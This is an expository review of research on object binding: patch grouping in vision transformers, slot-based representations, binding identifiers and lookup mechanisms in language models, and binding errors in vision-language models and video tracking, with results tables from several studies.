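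## Object grouping in pretrained vision models

An object table relies on a detector trained on images in which people have outlined the objects. A network might instead learn to group pixels into objects as a by-product of some other task. There were good reasons to doubt this before large vision transformers existed. *A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL* (van Steenkiste, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2019) argued that objects "do not simply emerge" in neural networks that learn models of the world.

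Van Steenkiste and colleagues started from the dilemma between the superposition catastrophe and the loss of a common format. Convolutional networks keep a common format, but each layer mixes neighbouring locations. After enough layers, the vector at any location depends on the whole image, so a change to the red block alters the vectors for the blue one. They concluded that a network needs a specialised mechanism for forming objects, such as attention or learned clustering.

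Vision transformers have attention in every layer and use the same weights for every patch. Nothing in their design specifies which patches make up an object, so any grouping has to come from training.

### Testing whether two patches belong together

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues looked for grouping of image patches by object. They trained probes to predict, from a pair of patch tokens, whether the two patches lie on the same object, a relation they called IsSameObject. They used photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined the objects, and kept the transformers' weights fixed.

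The form of the probe matters. Suppose one number in each token is +1 on the red block and −1 on the blue block. A linear probe can only add the two tokens' numbers, which gives 2 or −2 for patches on the same block and 0 for patches on different blocks. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2. Multiplying the numbers works, because the product is 1 for the same block and −1 for different blocks. The quadratic probe computes many such products for two tokens x and y,

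IsSameObject(x, y) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where W is a learned table with a weight for each product, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability.

Attention uses the same kind of expression as a quadratic probe. The score between one patch's query and another's key is (Qx) · (Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y, where Q and K are the layer's learned matrices. If a quadratic probe can detect the relation between two patches, the next attention layer could use that relation to control which patches exchange information.

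The quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onward. The table gives the best result for the large version of each model. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would score 72.6%.

| Model | What it learned to do | Accuracy (%) | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Give similar outputs for altered copies of an image | 90.2 | 64% |
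| Supervised transformer | Name the main object in an image | 84.2 | 42% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9 | 38% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 76.3 | 14% |

All four models have similar architectures, so the differences come mainly from training. The low score for MAE fits the earlier argument that reconstructing pixels does not favour any one division into objects.

DINOv2's tokens also encode more than each object's class. Li, Salehi and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it separated the individual cars, and towards the top it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. The probe worked best on a layer about three quarters of the way through the network.

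To find out whether DINOv2 uses this information, the experimenters used the probe's weights to pick out a part of each token that carries the signal, then shuffled that part among the patches of each image. They then trained new segmentation networks on the altered tokens. The average overlap with individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the error on DINOv2's original training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average signal of its true object, the overlap rose to 37.0%.

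This suggests that the signal helps DINOv2 do what it was trained to do. But the shuffled part of the token may also contain other information, and Li, Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between "feature" and "binding" parts. They also found only a modest correlation between the signal and the attention weights, about 0.2 at most in the middle layers they examined.

### Where the grouping weakens

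The overall accuracy hides large differences between pairs of patches. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance d between two patches of the same object. The average probability that the probe gave to "same object" roughly followed

a e^(−d/λ) + c,

where a, λ and c are fitted constants. With DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability on COCO photographs fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5 patches, so the part of the signal that depends on distance shrinks to 37% of its initial size after 5.5 patches and to 14% after 11. On ADE20K, accuracy on pairs from the same object dropped from 97.5% for objects covering 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those covering at least 64.

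Some fading with distance is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. Singal considers the constant c more informative, since it means that the signal does not fall to zero for distant patches. This remaining signal seems to depend on object class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, whereas a simple comparison of the features was only 5 to 6 points worse. Two distant patches may therefore seem to belong to the same object partly because they share a class, such as car.

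For a robot, the fading of links between distant patches of an object matters less than the confusion between objects of the same class. A program could follow strong links between neighbouring patches from one end of a long block to the other. But if two red blocks touched, a single false link between them would make the program treat them as one object.

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) investigated which cues produce the grouping. Their images contained two copies of the same random blob, with identical shape, colour and texture, so a probe could not separate the copies by appearance. They compared intact blobs with versions scrambled by either rotating each patch in place or moving the patches around within the area of the blobs. Across a range of models, probes did better when the outlines were continuous, but still did far better than chance on scrambled images, so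 an unbroken outline is only one of several cues.

Tartaglini and Lepori also found the parts of the network that detect this cue. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Certain heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended more strongly to a neighbouring patch when the outline continued smoothly into it. Replacing the outputs of five such heads with their averages lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, in at least some layers of each model. The experiments do not show how much outlines matter in photographs, which contain many other cues.

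### Telling apart objects of the same kind

Two identical blocks are the hardest case for a code that identifies objects by their features, but attention separates them better than the tokens do. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri et al., 2026) tested this with pairs of patches from the same image and category, such as two patches on one zebra or on two different zebras. The study balanced the pairs so that same-object and different-object pairs were equally common at every distance and direction. Without this balancing, distance alone ranked a random same-object pair above a random different-object pair 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

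On COCO, similarity between DINOv2's patch tokens scored 0.57, similarity between the values in its best attention head scored 0.62, and the attention weights between patches scored 0.74. The attention weights therefore reveal considerably more about which individual object a patch belongs to than the content that patches pass on, which reveals little.

MAE scored 0.77 on the same attention test, as high as any of the eight models, although it had barely beaten the baseline in the test by Li, Salehi and colleagues. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two tests used different pairs of patches and MAE models of different sizes. But a quadratic probe could in principle learn the same comparison that an attention head makes, so a weak result from a trained probe is poor evidence that a network lacks the information. MAE may group patches into objects better than its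 76.3% suggests.

Sabri and colleagues then computed an **attention address** for each patch by averaging the positions it attends to, weighted by attention. A patch that gives half its attention to column 3 and half to column 5 has its address in column 4. Patches on different parts of one object tend to share an address even if they look nothing alike. In photographs of several people, comparing addresses scored 0.935 at telling whether a head patch and a torso patch belonged to the same person, while comparing tokens scored 0.651.

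Identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses, and when the experimenters moved one copy, its address moved with it. This happened in layer 10 of 12, near the top of the network, where the earlier probe had begun to merge identical cars.

They also changed the part of a patch's query that specifies a region of the image. When they replaced this part in a patch on person A with the corresponding part from a patch on person B, the head redirected its attention towards B. An equally large random change had little effect. Later heads still preferred A, so the edit controlled where one head reads but not which person the rest of the network associated with the patch.

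Grouping patches by this part of the query gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.615 on COCO, compared with 0.289 for DINOv2's final features and 0.356 for the slot model SPOT. The index ignores the background, which the method split into fragments.

### What a grouping leaves out

In the images that Li, Salehi and colleagues used, DINOv2 had 1,369 patch tokens, so IsSameObject has about 936,000 values, one for each pair of tokens. Together these values could outline the red block, but none of them is a vector that represents it. The procedure put(x, y) needs one representation to assign to x and another to assign to y. A program would first have to use the pairwise values to group the tokens, then combine the tokens in each group into a description.

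Like segmentation masks, the groups have no names and no link to the groups in the next camera frame. Attention addresses are closer to variables, because many patches share one pointer to a region. But each head recomputes its addresses for every image, and Sabri and colleagues did not test whether any later computation uses an address as a variable that can stand for any object.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues predicted that grouping would not emerge, which looks too pessimistic for transformers. But this evidence does not show whether transformers meet their requirements for composition, such as assigning objects to roles while the system runs.

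### Slots trained on pretrained features

Slots supply the separate vectors that a pairwise grouping lacks, and pretrained features make slots usable on photographs. DINOSAUR, the standard method, applies Slot Attention to an encoder's output. From each slot k, a decoder predicts a feature vector ŷᵢₖ and a mask value mᵢₖ for every patch i. Training reduces the difference between the blended prediction and the feature hᵢ that a frozen DINO model gives for that patch:

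Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − Σₖ mᵢₖ ŷᵢₖ‖².

The original version of Slot Attention trained an ordinary convolutional encoder to produce its input. A later version, FT-DINOSAUR, starts from a pretrained DINO transformer and fine-tunes it.

The slots compress the image heavily. A small DINOv2 model produces 256 tokens of 384 numbers each, or 98,304 in total. Seven slots of 256 numbers each hold 1,792, about 1/55 as many.

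In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from this compression. They trained a small network to convert slots or patch tokens into the language model's format, then fine-tuned the language model to answer questions about images. They did this with four slot methods, two generations of DINO features and three families of language models with about 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. The table gives results for Phi-4, which has 3.8 billion weights. POPE contains questions about whether an object is in the picture, CV-Bench includes questions about spatial relations, and GQA contains questions about objects in photographs. RefCOCO requires the model to locate an object from a description, as the robot must when a person refers to "the red block".

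| Input to the language model | POPE | CV-Bench | GQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 86.8 | 62.9 | 61.9 | 65.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR slots, from DINOv2 | 82.5 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 43.9 |
| GLASS slots, from DINOv2 | 81.6 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 39.3 |
| DINOSAUR slots, from DINOv2 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 31.0 |
| Patches from the original DINO | 80.2 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 46.2 |

Slots score four to nine points lower than patches on question answering and at least 21 points lower on locating objects. Even patches from the older DINO beat every slot method on RefCOCO. The study's few exceptions were on CV-Bench, where, with the smallest language model, GLASS scored 46.7 and DINOv2's patches scored 44.3.

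With the same language model, FT-DINOSAUR scored 82.3 on POPE with 7 slots and 83.2 with 144, both below the 86.8 for patches. FT-DINOSAUR was trained with only 7 slots, so a model trained with more might still match patches.

Dey and colleagues then replaced each slot with the plain average of the DINOv2 patch tokens under that slot's mask. The average usually contained more usable information. With FT-DINOSAUR's seven masks, a linear classifier identified the object's category correctly 61.2% of the time from the average and 49.1% of the time from the slot. With 144 masks, the figures were 77.7% and 68.9%. They conclude that writing information into a slot loses some of it, beyond the loss from having fewer vectors.

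The evidence for that conclusion comes mostly from FT-DINOSAUR, whose slots use a fine-tuned encoder while the averages use the original DINOv2 features. In DINOSAUR, which leaves DINOv2 unchanged, slots and averages performed about equally well, both at 62.8%. Fine-tuning may therefore account for much of the difference.

The same experiment shows that good grouping still helps. When every object vector was an average of the original features, FT-DINOSAUR's more accurate masks led to better answers than DINOSAUR's, scoring 58.5 against 56.2 on CV-Bench. Dey and colleagues also used the IsSameObject probe to compare grouping in patch tokens with grouping by slots. The probe was more accurate on small and medium objects, with 79.2% against FT-DINOSAUR's 69.8% on small ones, while FT-DINOSAUR was more accurate on large objects. But this comparison gives the patches an advantage, because the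 probe learned from human outlines and the slot models did not.

### Where slots do help

The loss looks smaller relative to the amount of compression. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test that included a baseline in which the language model received random noise instead of an image. With one language model, this baseline answered 40.3% of GQA's questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for DINOSAUR's 7 slots and 61.8% for DINOv2's 196 patch tokens. The slots gave about three quarters of the patch tokens' improvement over the baseline, with one twenty-eighth as many tokens.

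Slots also held up well on photographs with unusual textures and backgrounds, where the best slot model scored 57.3% and DINOv2 scored 58.4%. They did worse relative to DINOv2 on SugarCrepe, where binding matters most. In this test, a model must choose between a correct caption and a subtly wrong one, such as one with two objects' attributes swapped. The best slot model scored 83.2% and DINOv2 scored 88.1%.

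Singh and colleagues found that how well a slot model outlined objects poorly predicted how useful it was. FT-DINOSAUR had the highest overlap with the objects in COCO, 36.1%, but it answered fewer questions correctly than DINOSAUR, whose overlap was 28.4%. They suggest that fine-tuning the encoder on a relatively small set of images damaged its features. That would also explain why FT-DINOSAUR's masks worked so well with the original features.

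The best evidence for slots comes from tests on new combinations of familiar properties. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) generated scenes in three styles and reserved 20% of the possible objects (combinations of properties such as shape, size and material) for testing. The easy training set contained all the other objects, and the medium and hard sets each contained about half as many kinds of object as the set before it. A transformer learned to answer questions about the scenes from either DINOv2's 256 patch tokens or DINOSAUR's 7 slots. The table shows its accuracy on the reserved objects in scenes styled after ClevrTex.

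| Question-answering network | Input | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 layers | Slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | Patches | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 5 layers | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots raised the small network's score by up to 12 points, but the larger network did about as well with patches, or better when the training data was varied. Having fewer vectors does not fully explain the slots' advantage in the small network. When Kapl and colleagues used k-means to reduce the patches to seven cluster centres, that network scored 16.5 points lower on the easy set than it did with all the patches.

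In the other two styles of scene, slots were never more than 1.6 points ahead. The slot models had trained on images like the test scenes and DINOv2 had not, which may have contributed to the slots' lead. Even so, a plausible explanation for the disagreement with Dey and colleagues is that a large pretrained language model can do much of the sorting into objects itself, whereas a small network with limited data benefits from input that is already sorted.

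### Segmentation models as an alternative

A network can also get separate object vectors without slots, by using a segmentation model to outline the objects and an image encoder to process each one separately. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, by Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, argues for this approach. It compares slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, on computer-generated scenes. Only one of the models, the slot model FT-DINOSAUR, had trained on these scenes. On the crowded scenes of MOVi-E, the average overlap was 29.9% for FT-DINOSAUR, 63.8% for HQES and 69.7% for SAM.

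The segmentation models learned from object outlines, while slot models learn without them. HQES was trained on about 151,000 labelled images and SAM on 11 million images. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to give up such data, and point out that infants also have more than still images to learn from, including motion and depth. Van Steenkiste and colleagues object that a segmenter trained in advance builds in one definition of an object, which a later reasoning step can't change to suit the task.

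To test whether separating objects is useful, Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each object, put it on a grey background and classified it with CLIP. One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which some birds appear against misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. On the group of pictures that CLIP classified least accurately, it scored 83.6% with the whole image, 92.1% with objects cut out using FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 96.0% with objects cut out using HQES's masks.

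These gains depended on picking the right mask, which the experimenters did using the correct label. When they instead chose masks by how confident several classifiers were, accuracy on Waterbirds with HQES fell to 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, a dataset with swapped backgrounds, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.6%, below the 91.9% that CLIP achieved with no masks. Similarly, a robot with perfect outlines of both blocks would still have to work out which outline the name A refers to.

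## Binding in language models and vision-language models

A language model doesn't have to find objects in its input, because text is already divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But if a person types "A is the red block and B is the blue block", the words "A" and "red" get separate vectors, and the model still has to record that A goes with red. The person could just as well have swapped the names, so this record can't be in the weights and must be in the activity that the sentence produces.

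### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for this record in LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion weights. Their texts placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lived. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a shared **binding identifier**. For pair number k,

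activity at the name = e + b(k)

activity at the country = a + c(k),

where e and a are the vectors for the name and the country, and b(k) and c(k) together form identifier k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches Bob's. The identifier contains nothing about Bob or Thailand, so it can link any name to any country, as a variable should.

To test the idea, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activity at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first. The countries varied from text to text, so their content cancelled out and left the difference between the two identifiers, c(2) − c(1). They then added this difference to the first country's activity and subtracted it from the second's, which swapped the identifiers but left the vectors for France and Thailand in place. They did the same with the names. The table shows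 how often the model gave the answer that the original text supports.

| Change to the activity | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' identifiers | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' identifiers | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of identifiers reversed the model's answers, and swapping both restored them. If the swaps had only damaged the activity, a second swap would have made the answers worse. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 97% or more.

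A language model can bind items by adding identifiers only because each sum has its own token. If the model summed all four tokens into one vector, the total would be the same whichever country went with Alice, which is the superposition catastrophe again. Tensor products avoid this problem by multiplying role and filler.

The identifiers do not depend on where the words are. When the experimenters altered the position signals so that the two names appeared to have traded places, the answers barely changed. Every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied used identifiers, and identifiers from one kind of text worked in another. But the model solved one question-answering task by a different mechanism.

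### Three ways to look up an answer

Binding two pairs is an easy case. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. They copied a model's activations at the last token of a question about one text and inserted them while the model was answering a question about another text.

| | Text to answer from | Text that supplies the activity |
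|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The model's new answer shows what the copied activity encoded. If it encoded "the second clause", the model should answer jam. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism. If it encoded "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer ale, by the lexical mechanism. If it encoded a pointer to the word "pie" itself, the model should answer pie, by the reflexive mechanism. If the copied activity had no effect, the model would still answer tea.

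In lists of 20 items, the positional mechanism controlled the answers near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of them, and many others came from neighbouring clauses, which suggests that the positional signal there was imprecise. The other two mechanisms gave sharper signals in the middle. A formula that combined all three predicted the model's answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating every item in the list as equally likely.

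This is compatible with the finding that identifiers don't depend on word positions. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position signals only after the model had processed the text, and by then it could already have numbered the pairs and stored the numbers.

Word order determines which of the other mechanisms a language model uses, because its attention reaches only earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store Tim's name at "tea", so it can answer "What does Tim love?" by finding where his name is stored. It can't store "tea" at "Tim", because "Tim" comes first. To answer "Who loves tea?", it has to retrieve a pointer stored at "tea" and follow it back to "Tim".

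The experimenters confirmed that the copied signal was a pointer by using an answer, "cod", that wasn't in the text the model was answering from. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied this signal, but it did when they copied the activity from one layer later, after the lookup.

They also blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information moved through the model. When the last token of the question could not attend to the name in the question during layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the token just after the name reduced accuracy to 8%, although blocking attention to that token alone lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The name is therefore the main source of the information, and the token after it holds a partial copy.

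Further experiments that blocked attention separated the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. On reflexive questions, which need a pointer, accuracy fell to 6% when the name in the question could not attend to the same word in the list. On lexical questions, accuracy was still 90% when the name could not attend to any item in the list, which makes sense if the model needs only the name to start the search.

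### Rereading the source

These experiments suggest that a language model looks up a binding when a question requires it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether it also keeps track of bindings as it reads. In their texts, an object such as a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, and a later sentence mentions the cup again. A probe applied to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, at that later mention identified the real colour 96% of the time and the painted one 94%, compared with 25% by guessing.

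The probe's success at the word "cup" is weak evidence for a record that travels with the cup, because when the text also described a second object, the probe could read that object's colours there almost as well. The probe read the cup's own colours better by only 7 points in Qwen and 9 in a second model, Pythia, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model rereads the binding from its source and does not hold it in a persistent store.

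A probe's failure is weak evidence by itself, but here it agrees with the attention-blocking results, in which the model's answer depended on access to earlier words. Both kinds of evidence come mainly from small models.

Even when a model has the right value, different computations may read it separately. In another test, the text gave a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Steele and colleagues found a few directions in Qwen's activity that controlled the colour it reported. Changing them flipped the reported colour every time but never changed the person it chose. Changing a different set of directions always changed the person, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The two were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where altering the reported colour also changed the person in 49% of cases. So a robot that correctly says A is red may not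 use the same information in its next step.

### Two bindings at one token

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can hold information about several entities. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. Their probe contained four classifiers that could each learn a different code for the same traits. Across all tokens and characters, it identified 56% of the traits, compared with 30% for a probe with one classifier and 7% for guessing.

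One classifier specialised in the character being described and another in the one before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots, though the slots are different directions within the same vector rather than separate vectors. The weights of the two classifiers were almost uncorrelated (0.11).

The model uses the two codes for different things. Replacing the prior-entity information on Bob's tokens could change the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" and could make it report a conflict between neighbouring characters with opposite traits. But altering the same information had no effect when the model had to decide whether anyone in the list was tall, or name the tall character. For those questions, it used the information on Alice's own tokens. A probe can read Alice's height at Bob's tokens, but the model doesn't use it there to answer a direct question.

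Some sentences give one noun two bindings, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to complete a sentence about what one of them prepares or consumes. Qwen3-32B scored little better than chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 made regular errors. A model could reach 75% by storing one of the two bindings at each noun and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect when the text used four separate sentences, so the vocabulary did not cause the errors.

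Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models in the test, usually got the sentences right. Bogdan and Lindsey did not establish how, but they raised the possibility that these models put the second binding on the following full stop. The test required an immediate answer, whereas a model that can reason in writing may first rewrite the sentence as four simple ones.

### How many bindings a model can recall

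*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how recall declines as the number of name-task pairs grows. Each test listed K names, each with a one-word task, and the model had to supply the task for one name. The main measure, K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's single-pair score to chance.

Among 11 models with up to 3 billion weights, K₅₀ grew roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.82. At that rate, doubling the number of weights raises K₅₀ by about 77%. The fit is loose and includes only four model families.

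In a coarser test of 29 open models with up to 12 billion weights, the halfway point ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, the most the test could measure. Size alone did not explain the differences, since the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs as they grew from 410 million weights to 12 billion. The median was 3 pairs for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for those with newer methods.

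Unrelated text between the list and the question greatly reduced recall. With eight pairs, 256 tokens of filler lowered the median recall of eight models from 54% to 20%. Even with one pair, the filler reduced recall by a median of 14 points across 12 models.

Recall scores can't distinguish a binding that the model has lost from one that it stores but fails to retrieve. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict individual errors from a pair's position in the list and from the overlap between the vectors for different names. Position helped, but overlap added almost nothing. This fits a failure to locate the right pair better than a lack of capacity to store it, though a longer list also puts more text between a pair and the question. The tests included no models near the frontier, so these results describe fairly small open models that answer immediately.

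### Crowded images

A vision-language model must also handle images, where the items aren't separated in advance. In 2024 the leading models did this badly. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks from research on human vision. All four models found a green circle among red circles perfectly, with anywhere from 4 to 50 other objects in view. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The scenes were equally crowded in both tasks, so the number of objects can't explain the difference.

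Campbell and colleagues attributed binding errors to features shared between objects, and built a scene-description test to measure this sharing. They counted **feature triplets**, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A red cube, a red ball and a blue ball form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a blue cube. A scene of four objects has no triplets if every colour and shape is different, and four if the objects cover every combination of two colours and two shapes, because any three of them then form a triplet.

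The models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects and made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets, which is good evidence that feature binding is a cause of the errors. The same study's counting results are less direct evidence. Accuracy dropped sharply from six objects upwards and was lowest when all the objects were identical. Identical objects have no differing features to swap, so that result reflects difficulty telling objects apart more than difficulty matching colours with shapes.

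### Positions as identifiers

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses positions in the image much as language models use binding identifiers. The model saw several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and had to describe the remaining one, which it did in three stages.

1. In layers 5 to 15, it matched each object in the caption to the image by its features and recorded that object's position.
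2. Around layers 18 to 21, certain attention heads computed the position of the object that the caption had not yet mentioned.
3. In layers 21 to 27, other heads used this position to fetch the object's colour and shape from the image patches.

To test the last stage, the experimenters used a simpler task, naming the colour of a given shape in a grid of four. They calculated the average difference between the key vectors at two positions, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. Since keys determine where attention goes, this should make the model retrieve the wrong object's colour. It did in 93% to 99% of cases when they changed layers 21 to 28, and much less often when they changed only the earlier layers.

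The same positions explain part of the binding errors. The experimenters compared scenes where objects shared colours and shapes with scenes where they were as distinct as possible. The model's internal record of position was weaker when objects shared features. The experimenters then replaced the activity at layer 18 with the average activity for the same position from the scenes with distinct objects.

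| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects sharing features | Sharing features, with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so a blurred position is one cause of the errors but not the only one. It is still unclear why shared features blur the position. The first stage may be responsible, because a search for a green triangle will partly match every green object and every triangle. Layer 18 is in the language-model part of the system, which is consistent with Dey and colleagues' finding that most binding errors arise there.

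Assouel and colleagues examined one model on neatly arranged grids. Like other location-based codes, these positions would fail to track a moving block.

### Pointing at one object at a time

People avoid this kind of confusion by attending to objects in turn. A vision-language model can do something similar by writing the coordinates of each object before it answers, a method introduced with the Molmo models. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, by Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), examined why this helps.

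As Molmo-7B wrote the coordinates of objects, its attention moved from object to object. The centre of its attention matched the written coordinates best in layer 19, although training had supervised only the text. When the experimenters replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they inserted the attention for an earlier object, the model did not start counting again from that object, so it keeps some record of what it has already covered.

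Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to first list every object with its coordinates, shape and colour. Trained on scenes with at most one target, both versions learned to find a target among 50 objects. Only the listing version stayed accurate on scenes with several targets, even though these should be easier. Both versions also learned to count up to 10 objects, but on scenes with 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% while the listing version still did well.

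Part of that collapse may have occurred because neither version was trained on correct answers above 10, but the pointing version also had a written list to count from. Before training, Qwen's attention went largely to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Training it to point directed much more of its attention to the target.

Writing coordinates gives each object its own tokens, so the model can use the binding methods that work in text, though it probably has the same limits in long lists. The method also needs training examples with correct coordinates. A program can produce these for drawn shapes, but not easily for every task. On photographs, the pointing version counted better than the direct one beyond the training range, but both had trouble even with the numbers they had trained on.

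### Keeping track in video

In a video, a model must also keep track of which object is which as they move. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STRAND*, built a test of this from 88 videos averaging three minutes. Fifty trained annotators recorded the objects in each video and what happened to them, and a language model turned these records into 977 yes-or-no questions. One question is whether player 1 blocks player 10's shot in a football clip. The answer is no, because the shot that player 1 blocked was player 22's.

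Each question comes with smaller ones about the facts behind it, such as who shot first. A model can guess a yes-or-no answer, so the main score counts a question only if the model also gets all the smaller ones right. A system that receives the questions without the video scores 21.4% on this measure.

| System | Main question right | Supporting facts right too |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.4% | 38.9% |
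| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with object records | 77.1% | 59.4% |

Identity questions were among the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both the question and its supporting facts right in 31% of cases. GPT-5's score on the main questions is below chance if yes and no answers were equally common, so something other than poor tracking may have affected it.

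None of these systems is among the strongest public models of December 2026, so the table does not show what the best models can do in crowded scenes. The gap between generations can be large. For example, only the newest models succeeded on the double-binding sentences.

The last row shows a system that Nguyen and colleagues built around Gemini 3 Flash. It cuts the video into 15-second pieces, lists the objects and their states in each, and links the lists with fixed matching rules so that each object keeps the same identity throughout. The result resembles the explicit object tables that roboticists use. The system makes more model calls than Gemini alone, but a version built on Qwen models kept a lead of 8 to 13 points when the researchers equalised the number of frames, the number of calls or the amount of text.

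Replacing the matching rules in the Gemini version with a summary written by a language model lowered the score on the main questions by only 0.4 points, so careful linking of identities may not be what helps a strong model. Shuffling the records in time lowered the score much more, from 77.1% to 65.3%. Even with the records in order, the system correctly answered 78.8% of the smaller questions about single facts but only 61.4% of those about which of two events came first.
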